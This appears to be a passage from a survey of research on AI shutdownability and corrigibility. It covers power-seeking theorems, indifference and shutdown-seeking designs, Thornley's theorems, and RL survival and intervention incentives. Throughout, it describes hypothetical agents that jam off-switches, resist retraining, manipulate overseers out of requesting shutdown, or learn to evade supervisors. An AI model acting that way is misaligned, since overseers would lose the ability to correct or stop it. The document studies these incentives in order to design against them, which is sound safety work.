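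Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because more capable models are better at telling a test from real use and will represent the two less similarly. Their definition of safety is also narrow. An agent passes if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists first, so adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step would make any environment count as safe. The theorem is most informative for an agent that shuts down quickly and is used in conditions very close to those of its tests.

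### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses ordinary decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. He considers an agent whose desires are selected at random and finds that it is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. He wrote an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, so safety organizations have supported critics of the thesis as well as its defenders.

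The bias against chance is the least obvious of the three. Suppose the value an agent places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve, and the agent must choose between one certain outcome and two coin flips, each between two further outcomes. The certain outcome is best for about 37% of the possible desires, and each coin flip for about 32%. This is because a coin flip is worth the average of its two outcomes, and an average is less often extreme than a single value.

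Shutdown leaves little to chance but also gives the agent no later options, so one of Gallow's biases favours it and another counts against it. When a reader asked about a decision in which the two conflict, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger. This matters for the theorems because, in the corridor example, the three rooms count as three options only if the robot can choose among them. If chance decided which room the robot ended up in, staying on would be worth the average of the three rewards. With uniform rewards, shutdown would then be best for half of the reward functions instead of a quarter.

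The bias toward keeping present desires would give an agent a reason to resist modification, as the parcel robot does when its operator plans to retrain it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute this, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. Other philosophers question the instrumental convergence thesis more generally. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it.

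Gallow wrote that his assumptions about rationality are standard, and that critics should question how he assigns probabilities to the agent's possible desires. An obvious objection is that he makes the desires too random, since an agent that values one outcome will usually value similar outcomes too. Gallow asked anyone who objected to his distribution to propose another.

### Which reward functions does training produce?

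The same question applies to the theorems about MDPs. Turner and colleagues give every member of an orbit equal weight, but acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely in practice. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants the robot in the corridor to switch itself off at the end of its shift would give the off state the highest reward, and the one-in-four count would then be irrelevant. But if a designer rewards only sorted parcels, a sufficiently patient robot does better by staying on, however small the positive reward. The probability that a real system will favor shutdown can therefore be higher or lower than the share of reward functions that do.

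The count also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. If the robot could switch itself off in any of 100 places, and the model treated each as a separate end state, shutdown would be best for 100 out of 103 reward functions. Real robots that are off can differ from one another in countless details, and so can real robots that are running. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these differences a model should include.

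Turner himself came to doubt that a reward function describes what a trained agent pursues. He and Tadepalli explain in a footnote to their 2022 paper that policy-gradient methods use reward to adjust the network. This shapes how the agent behaves in new situations, but doesn't ensure that it will try to maximize reward there. A parcel robot might learn a habit of lifting boxes onto a belt without ever estimating the future reward it would lose by shutting down, so it would never make the calculation that favors jamming the switch.

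In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the original theory. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in RL. A footnote in a revised version of the NeurIPS paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, is milder. It says that reward functions sometimes roughly describe an agent's goals, as in chess when only winning is rewarded, and sometimes do not.

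In the 2023 note, Turner is less critical of the retargetability paper, which he says treats reward functions more realistically. In that paper, he and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If they are right, a count over reward functions could still describe trained agents that do not maximize reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which draws on the results of 2021, 2022 and 2023, calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. Researchers could test Turner and Tadepalli's speculation on a small scale by training many agents on varied rewards, placing them all in an unfamiliar maze with an off-switch, and counting how many avoid it.

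## Can an agent be designed to accept shutdown?

The power-seeking theorems concern objectives that nobody chose with shutdown in mind. A designer can instead look for an objective, or a pattern of preferences, under which the agent gains nothing by disabling its off switch. Several such designs exist, most with a proof, but each proof depends on conditions that a real system might not meet. In 2023, Carey and Everitt wrote that no algorithm yet gave systems an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

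### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in a 2010 technical report, and Soares and colleagues examined it in their 2015 paper. The designer gives the agent extra reward equal to what it would lose by being shut down. Suppose an operator may switch the parcel robot off before its next step, which would lose it 10 in reward from future sorting. If the designer adds 10 to its reward whenever the operator presses the button, being switched off and carrying on are both worth 10. Jamming the switch would reduce the robot's reward by 2 and gain it nothing, and the robot also has no reason to get the button pressed.

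The right payment depends on what the agent has done so far, because a robot at a busier conveyor belt has more to lose. In the version that Carey and Everitt analyze, the payment is

E[normal reward | no request] − E[shutdown reward | request],

calculated separately for each way the agent might act before a request arrives. The normal reward is for the task, and the shutdown reward is for shutting down properly. With this payment, the agent acts beforehand as if no request could ever come.

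An agent that plans this way has no reason to maintain its off-switch. Suppose the wire to the button is fraying, and repairing it would lose the robot 0.5 in sorting. If the robot repairs the wire, it gets 9.5 whether or not the operator presses the button. If it doesn't, it gets 10 either way, from the payment if the button works and from sorting if the button fails, so it leaves the wire to break. For the same reason, it would build a second robot with no switch if that increased the number of parcels sorted. Soares and colleagues identified both problems, which violate their requirements about repairing safety measures and preserving control over new agents.

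Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects this. The agent scores each plan in a world where the request arrives and in one where it doesn't, then chooses the plan with the highest total. It ignores any effect its actions have on whether the request arrives. Suppose failing to shut down on request carries a penalty of 20. Leaving the wire alone scores 10 in the world without a request and −20 in the other, for a total of −10. Repairing it scores 9.5 and 0, for a total of 9.5, so the robot repairs it.

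Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people well informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a human wants shutdown half the time, and the agent can manipulate her so that she sometimes fails to ask for it. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her because this slightly increases their normal reward, not to avoid shutdown, and then obey whatever she says. Her average utility is −1/4, whereas an agent that always shut down would have given her 0.

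Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) builds a similar compensating term into a safety layer for agents that can reason about changing their own utility function. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large class of environments, and that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which partly answers the objection about upkeep. The proof excludes environments with forces strong enough to break the layer. Carey and Everitt include Holtman's work among the indifference methods, none of which they consider sufficient for corrigibility in the 2015 sense.

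### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt themselves began with the behavior they wanted and worked back to an algorithm. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after she does. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

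1. Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
2. Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing would be worse for her than stopping.
3. Caution: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave her worse off than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

An agent that meets all three conditions cannot harm the human on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so her expected result is at least as good as if the agent always shut down. Caution guarantees that the expected result of always shutting down is at least 0. Without caution, an agent could put itself in charge of the electricity network and make shutdown so harmful that she would never request it.

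An agent might also stop whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment, and they show that it leaves people with less control. One possible chatbot manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she says. It always stops when she would be better off without it, so it counts as shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, the same policy would give her a utility of −1, whereas shutting down would give her 0.

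Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems would not obstruct them if they changed their minds. An agent is non-obstructive if the human, after her values and behavior change, still does at least as well as she would with the agent off. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, as long as the change doesn't make a vigilant human inattentive. This partly confirms a conjecture by Michael Dennis that only corrigible agents are non-obstructive. It also gives a reason to want obedience even from an agent that is good at guessing what people want.

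Because the definition concerns behavior, researchers can test whether an agent meets it without looking inside the agent. The definition still permits some manipulation. An agent that manipulated people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer could meet the definition, because on balance people would be right to let it continue.

The algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose maximizes a reward subject to the three conditions. It works if at least one policy satisfies them, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could tell the agent to maximize it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, or penalties for large and irreversible effects. They expect some of these to fall short, because their theorem requires the human to be vigilant with probability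 one.

### Thornley's three theorems

Another approach is to identify which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with its shutdown button, and then remove one of them. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to influence whether anyone does, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

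His first theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed. These conditions are weaker than requiring the agent to maximize expected utility, so the theorem covers more agents than the results in the 2015 paper.

The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that useful agents can rarely lack such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can shut down early or late, having found 0 to 5 facts, and for either shutdown time it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one, it must prefer 4 facts with a late shutdown to 3 with an early one, because it prefers 4 to 3 when shutdown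 is late. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem shows that a patient agent will interfere with the button even when doing so takes time and energy. Suppose the fact-finding agent could either discover 50 facts now and then be shut down, or spend this step blocking the button and discover 101 facts in the next. If it values a fact found one step later half as much as one found now (a discount factor of 0.5), the later facts are worth 50.5, so it gives up all 50 to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would give up as many as 90. Likewise, an agent that would rather be shut down will make sacrifices to get the button pressed.

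An agent with no patience would always take whatever reward was available at the next step, and would be nearly useless. Thornley concludes that making an agent more patient makes it more useful but also more willing to give up reward to control the button. Impatience keeps an agent safe only if interfering with the button always requires giving up more reward than the agent is willing to lose. The parcel robot, for example, accepts shutdown if its discount factor is below two thirds, but a robot that impatient would neglect any maintenance that took several steps to produce a benefit.

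An agent that does not interfere with the shutdown button must violate at least one condition of the theorems, so Thornley uses them to list the conditions a designer might try to make an agent violate.

| Condition | What it requires | Thornley's view of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | A preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available | Armstrong's compensation does this; promising, but such agents still fail in some cases |
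| Backward induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | Hard to see how the agent could be useful |
| Better chances | A higher probability of a preferred outcome is better | The agent could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Possible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference | Possible, but hard to see how it would help |
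| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent has no objection to interfering with the button as such | Part of a solution at most |
| Completeness (second and third theorems) | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | The one he chose to pursue |

Thornley gives two reasons to doubt that training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would be enough. The aversion might be too narrow, because an agent punished for blocking the button could learn to avoid only that, and still make threats, build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. It might also be too weak, and could hold throughout training but give way when the agent encounters a much larger opportunity than it has seen before. Nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to rule out either possibility.

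### Agents with no preference about how long they run

People's preferences are not always complete. Someone who can't decide between two jobs usually remains undecided if one of them offers a dollar more. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have decided it. Thornley proposes giving an agent this kind of gap in its preferences between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but would have no preference between a long run with 5 facts and a short run with 1.

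On this account, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it. If it has no preference between two options, it chooses between them at random. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long run should pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to train this behavior. The agent plays the same small maze many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. In each play, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

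λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *i* is the number of the current play, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length, and *k* is the number of run lengths available. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4. Dividing by *m* makes both coins worth 1, so the larger coin gives the agent no reason to choose the long run. The other factor penalizes repetition. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in its first play, choosing it again earns about 0.95, and switching to the short run earns about 1.05. After ten long runs in a row, an eleventh would earn 0.59 and a short one 1.69. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose each length with equal probability.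 Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this reward does this and collects as much as possible within each length.

Earlier agents learned the intended behavior, but they were very simple and each learned only one maze. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used PPO and A2C, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, to train neural networks on 976 mazes, then tested them on 200 new ones. The agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a neutrality scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability. An agent that picks one length about 79% of the time scores 0.75. The agents collected about three quarters of the coins available within their chosen lengths, which was 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more than agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues think random choice may have reduced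 overfitting to the training mazes.

### From random choice to leaving the button alone

Choosing at random between run lengths doesn't by itself make an agent safe. A real agent rarely picks its shutdown time directly, but it may be able to change the odds of being shut down at a given time. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will never give up anything of value to change those odds, because it compares options by adding up their value at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is.

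Suppose a robot is equally likely to have a short run worth 2 or a long run worth 10. By spending 1, it can raise the probability of the long run to 90%. An ordinary agent compares

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2,

and pays. Thornley's agent compares 2 + 10 = 12 with 1 + 9 = 10, and doesn't. It acts as a person might who was certain that nothing she did could affect when she would die.

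A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests this on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about runs of fixed length, then tested them on 500 prompts of a different kind, in which they could pay to make a longer run more likely. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For each model, the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely answer fell from more than half to less than 1%.

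The training carried over only partly to a kind of choice the models had not been trained on. An agent that gave something up to delay its shutdown in 30% of cases would not be safe if it had many opportunities to do so. Llama also generalized too broadly from the training, and tended to avoid influencing its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every run length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. In all of these tests the models picked answers about imaginary agents, which is much easier to train than behavior over a long task.

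The design also guarantees nothing about new agents. In the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that such an agent would create others if that looked worthwhile at every possible run length. The defender expects this to be manageable because an exact copy would have the same preferences, and because people would probably notice what the agent was doing, since it would not go to extra trouble to hide it.

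### Agents that want to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. An operator might promise to switch the parcel robot off once it has sorted 100 parcels. The robot would then have a reason to sort quickly and no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

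The robot must not be able to reach the button itself, or it would press it immediately and sort nothing. It would also throw parcels at the staff if that got it switched off sooner than sorting would. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, and Thornley's first theorem predicts the same behavior, since the agent prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that such an agent ends up switched off when it misbehaves, whereas one that resists shutdown stays on. They also think the design could serve as a tripwire, because if an agent escapes its restrictions and shuts itself down, its developers learn that it was capable of escaping. The reply is reasonable if the quickest route to shutdown is harmless. It is weaker if the quickest route is to do serious damage, or if the agent wants to stay off and so has a reason to act against anyone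 who could restart it.

Cullen and colleagues mention a milder variant, in which the agent's utility function covers only a limited period and the agent prefers to shut down afterward. Like the parcel robot at the end of an episode, it then has no future work left to protect. This doesn't help an operator who needs to stop the agent before the period ends.

### Three constructions from 2025

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one that leads the agent to accept correction. At each step, the agent predicts how much reward it would earn if it could refuse any update without penalty. That prediction becomes its reward for the step, even if it accepts the update. The parcel robot would be credited with 10 for leaving the switch alone, because it would earn 10 if it could ignore the operator without penalty. Jamming the switch would still reduce its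 reward by 2, so it would be credited with only 8.

The design resembles utility indifference with the compensation given in advance. Hudson's gridworld experiments suggest that agents can learn such goals. Most other proposals lack experimental support, and Cullen and colleagues name only Hudson's method, safe interruptibility and their own approach as designs that have it. Hudson's method needs an agent that maximizes only the reward for its current step, since one that looked further ahead might still have an incentive to protect its later rewards. It also needs accurate predictions of what would happen after a refusal, which an agent that always complies never observes.

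In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separate ones, ranked in this order: deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The ranking is lexicographic, so no gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on a higher one. Weights can enforce this ranking because the task reward has a fixed maximum. If sorting can earn at most 10 points in total and each act of disobedience loses 11 points, disobeying always leaves the agent worse off. Nayebi proves that such agents are corrigible in a one-round off-switch game with private information. For longer interactions, in which the agent may create others, the proof bounds the probability of a violation even if the agent has learned each of the five rewards imperfectly.

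The parcel robot's fine of 8 for overriding its operator was a simple version of the same idea, and Soares and colleagues' objection to such fines applies here too. If the learned measure of deference misses some form of manipulation, the agent loses nothing by using it, so the ordering gives no protection against it. Nayebi's bound covers errors that are small on average, but a large error in a rare situation may matter more.

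Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker may have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one could build an agent that obeys while the program runs and disobeys if it finishes. Deciding whether this agent will ever disobey would mean deciding whether the program ever finishes, which Turing proved no general method can do. The result rules out a single test for all agents over an unlimited future, but designers can still prove things about a particular agent. Nayebi also gives an efficient way to check for violations within a fixed number of steps.

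Overman and Bayati study an oversight game in which the agent keeps its existing policy but also chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. They analyze cases where the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that a single function tracks how much either side gains by changing its own strategy. In these cases, under a further assumption about what the human values, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot make the human worse off. In their gridworld simulation, the agent learned to ask in risky places and act alone in safe ones.

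This guarantee depends on how the two sides' rewards are related, so it can't protect against an agent whose objective conflicts with the human's in ways the game leaves out. The off-switch game has the same weakness when the robot's model of its owner is wrong. The practical advantage is that a company could add such a layer to a system it has already trained.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the theorems show what their users need. He is interested in the narrow case where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and someone asks it to stop. Thornley's first theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it anything. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to.

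A shutdown request can change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 to an agent, and a request raises its estimate of the chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to 1%. Continuing is then worth about −90, so the agent does better to stop. Second, interfering with the shutdown would now defy the request. An agent that respects people's wishes may not mind touching a button in general, but will mind doing so after they have told it to shut down, so the condition about indifference to attempted manipulation no longer holds for that agent.

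Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, arguing that training also guides agents in unfamiliar situations. The same argument applies to shutdown requests. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and an agent could similarly learn to honor shutdown requests in new situations.

Thorstad also thinks Thornley's design has a high safety tax, which is the performance a system loses because of a safety measure. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to gain three more and collect both coins in the maze. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one with Thornley's preferences presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares its reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. That argument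 fails because paying affects whether you go to jail, and the agent similarly ignores the effect of pressing the button on how long it runs.

### What the designers can answer

Thorstad's point about requests applies only to agents that care about the danger or about the person asking. The parcel robot's objective depends only on how many parcels it sorts, so learning that it is about to cause a disaster gives it no reason to stop unless the disaster would interrupt the sorting. Designers want a shutdown mechanism mainly for systems whose values have turned out wrong, and in those systems respect for requests may have gone wrong too. Thornley's doubts about a trained aversion to manipulation also apply here, since respect for requests could likewise be too narrow or too weak.

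Thorstad would reply that an agent can have imperfect values without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. He writes of his dog that it "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me." This fairly describes the gap in the argument but doesn't show that the gap can't be closed. How much insurance is justified depends on how likely it is that an agent would cause a catastrophe despite such a warning, and neither his paper nor the theorems estimate that.

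On the safety tax, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They chose it because counting all the coins would reward an agent for prolonging its own run, which is the behavior they want to remove. The proportion lost is also limited, because an agent that chooses the long run half the time keeps at least half of that run's reward on average, however large the reward is. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 4, choosing at random yields 3 on average, a loss of 25%. Thorstad is right, though, that the number of coins lost has no upper limit, and with ten possible lengths the agent could lose up to 90%.

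The loss in performance would be smaller when the agent doesn't need to decide how long it runs. A warehouse robot whose shift ends at six can sort as well as any other until then, and if the job needs another hour, the operator can extend the shift. The loss is larger when staying in operation is part of doing the job well. A delivery drone that treats a crash as just another way for its run to end has no reason to use battery power to avoid one so that it can make later deliveries. Its designers would have to penalize the damage separately and make sure that the penalty didn't also give the drone a reason to avoid being switched off.

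## Does reinforcement learning study the same problem under other names?

Searches for "corrigibility" miss papers, possibly many, that treat an agent's termination as a detail of its training. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that research on near-term and long-term safety shares vocabulary and technical problems, particularly in reinforcement learning, and they give corrigibility as an example. If they are right, the counts are small partly because some papers describe the same problem in different words.

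Three questions help to tell a real match from a resemblance:

1. Does the model include the agent's own ending, or a change to the agent?
2. Can the agent influence whether this happens?
3. Does anyone measure the resulting incentive, or remove it?

For the off-switch game, the answer to all three questions is yes. The second question needs care because an agent can avoid being stopped either by behaving so that nobody wants to stop it or by interfering with the means of stopping it, as the parcel robot does when it jams its switch.

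### When the end of an episode is worth nothing

RL software usually treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. The Q-learning target for the final step is then just the last reward. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars to drive fast, shows how a crash removes any reward the car could have received by driving on.

As with the parcel robot, giving the end of an episode a value of 0 encourages the agent to prolong the episode if every other step has a positive reward, and to end it early if every other step has a negative reward.

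In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward function. In a popular method called GAIL, a classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for moves that look like the expert's. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert, a common choice of reward is −log(1 − D). This is never negative, so the agent can only gain by prolonging the episode.

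In the three-state example, a robot starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can go to the goal, which ends the episode, or return to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal. Suppose the robot goes back once before finishing. A fully trained classifier then gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.3, 0.477 and 0, respectively.

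With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth

0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77.

Going back once before finishing is worth 1.06, and going back and forth forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 15. A robot in state 2 therefore gets 0.477 if it finishes and about 14.9 if it never does. The difference, about 14.5, is a shutdown incentive. In this case, a discount factor below about 0.73 would remove it.

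These calculations hold the classifier fixed, whereas GAIL keeps retraining it as the robot's behavior changes, but the problem also appeared in experiments. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 600 human demonstrations of tasks that it should finish quickly, and with the always-positive reward it failed completely to learn them. They also trained a one-legged hopping robot with an untrained classifier that output 1/2 for every move, so the robot earned the same reward for every step before it fell. Without seeing any demonstrations, it still reached about a third of the expert's score.

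The reward log(D) creates the opposite bias. It is always negative, so it gives agents a reason to end their episodes early. Another method, AIRL, can give rewards of either sign, but they are mostly negative early in training because the classifier can easily distinguish the agent's moves from the expert's. Agents then often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn a reward for the end state as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the end state pays 0.3 per step:

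| What the robot does | Total if the end state pays 0 | Total if it pays 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 0.77 | 30.2 |
| Goes back once, then finishes | 1.06 | 29.9 |
| Goes back and forth forever | 15.1 | 15.1 |

This resembles the compensatory reward in utility indifference, but here it depends on the demonstrations, so the agent learns to finish when the expert would instead of becoming indifferent. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out two practical drawbacks of the remedy, which turns a finite task into an infinite one and needs extra code around each environment.

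Kostrikov and colleagues, at Google Brain and New York University, wanted faster learning and unbiased rewards, and they treated the incentive as a fault in the reward function. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it "survival bias". A footnote in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* traces the looping behavior to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, whose group later wrote the off-switch paper. So about fifteen years before anyone used the word "corrigibility" for AI, RL researchers knew that a badly chosen reward could make an agent put off the end of its task.

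### Time limits

Experimenters often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps so they can start again from somewhere else. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that many RL programs handle these stops wrongly. They were at Imperial College London, and the paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

If the time limit is part of the task, they say, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, the agent can wait, which earns no reward, or jump, which earns a reward of 1 but puts it in a trap where it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but the agent can't do that without knowing when the last moment is. When they gave a hopping robot its remaining time, it learned to leap forward just before the end and fall over. Without that information, and with no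 discounting, it learned to stand still and collect its bonus for staying upright.

If the time limit is only a convenience for training, the agent should learn as though the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues do this with a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. It still counts expected future rewards in the learning target, *r* + γV(*s′*), where V(*s′*) is the estimated value of the state in which time ran out. With this method, a hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

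An agent can't influence a fixed clock, so this work gives a different answer to the second question from the off-switch game. But Pardo and colleagues say their method is valid for early endings with any cause outside the environment itself. An operator's shutdown could be one. Recorded as an ordinary ending, shutdown is worth 1 to the parcel robot, and jamming the switch is worth 8. Recorded as a time-out, complying is worth

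1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10,

so the robot leaves the switch alone. A routine correction to training software would then have the same effect as Armstrong's compensation. It works only if the robot has a reliable estimate of what it would have earned by carrying on, which it can get only from episodes that nobody cut short. A robot that understood its switch and planned ahead could still work out that the sorting would stop.

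### Staying upright

Researchers who train simulated bodies to walk create a survival incentive on purpose. They end the episode when the body falls over and reward balance with a bonus for each step before that. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the effect of such a bonus in a simulated body with muscles. The reward is 1 minus a penalty for effort, and the paper calls the effect of the constant 1 "substantial survival pressure". Training the body for survival alone raised the average episode length only from 922 steps to 935, a difference within the margin of error, so the constant was already providing nearly all the useful incentive to stay upright.

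*Arrive and Survive* (2026) goes further and trains agents to reach goals with only one safety signal, which is that some episodes end in failure. The method it builds on compares only the futures that agents go on to experience, not those that failure cut off. A route on which half the agents crash can then look as good as a safe one, because the survivors do equally well on both. The paper accounts for the missing probability, and its agents survive more often and reach more goals. The correction strengthens their incentive to avoid being ended, which is sensible when the ending is a fall or a crash.

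More commonly, safe RL gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and requires the agent to keep its expected total cost below a limit. A designer could encode obedience by attaching a cost to jamming the switch. But like the penalties that Soares and colleagues distrusted, this constraint would forbid the action without removing the agent's incentive to take it.

An agent's return is calculated the same way whether an episode ends because the robot fell or because an operator pressed a button. Designers want the robot to avoid falling but accept the button press, so a general tendency to prolong episodes can't be right for both.

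### Interventions as penalties

In robotics, a person often watches a robot as it learns and takes over when something goes wrong. The robot can learn from these takeovers by copying what the person does. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats them as a penalty instead. The step before an intervention earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. Ordinary RL then trains the robot to "minimize the occurrence of intervention".

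They explain this with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations. The person also doesn't need to be good at the task, only at noticing mistakes. In a simulated hopping task, an agent trained with an expert who scored about 15% of the reference level scored 108%. A real robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters in about 20 minutes of practice, and succeeded every time.

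RLIF deliberately trains agents to avoid interventions, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that don't learn to avoid them. Under RLIF, their warehouse robot would earn −1 on about half its trips outdoors, because of the rain, and never less than 0 indoors, so it would stay indoors even if the outdoor work mattered more. Luo and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that people are more likely to intervene when the robot's action is worse. When their simulated supervisor instead intervened at random, the average score on a pen-turning task was 35, compared with 78 when it responded to bad actions.

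An RLIF robot scores 0 whether it works well and nobody steps in, works badly where the supervisor can't see it, or prevents the supervisor from taking over. In their section on limitations, Luo and colleagues mention the safety of letting a robot explore under supervision, but not the possibility that it might learn to evade the supervisor. This omission is reasonable for a robot arm that has no information about the person holding the controls.

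A milder form of evasion has already appeared in simulation. Pronovost and colleagues, from the University of Washington, Google DeepMind and the Mila institute, trained a lunar lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped and never landed. They attribute this to the many different policies that avoid interventions. A supervisor who objects to every action except the best one leaves only the best policy, but if the supervisor objects to just one bad action, nearly every policy is left and RLIF has no basis for choosing a useful one. Their own method also penalizes the agent for departing from an earlier policy that reflects some knowledge of the task. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, landers trained with RLIF succeeded 1% of the time and those trained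 with the new method succeeded 99% of the time.

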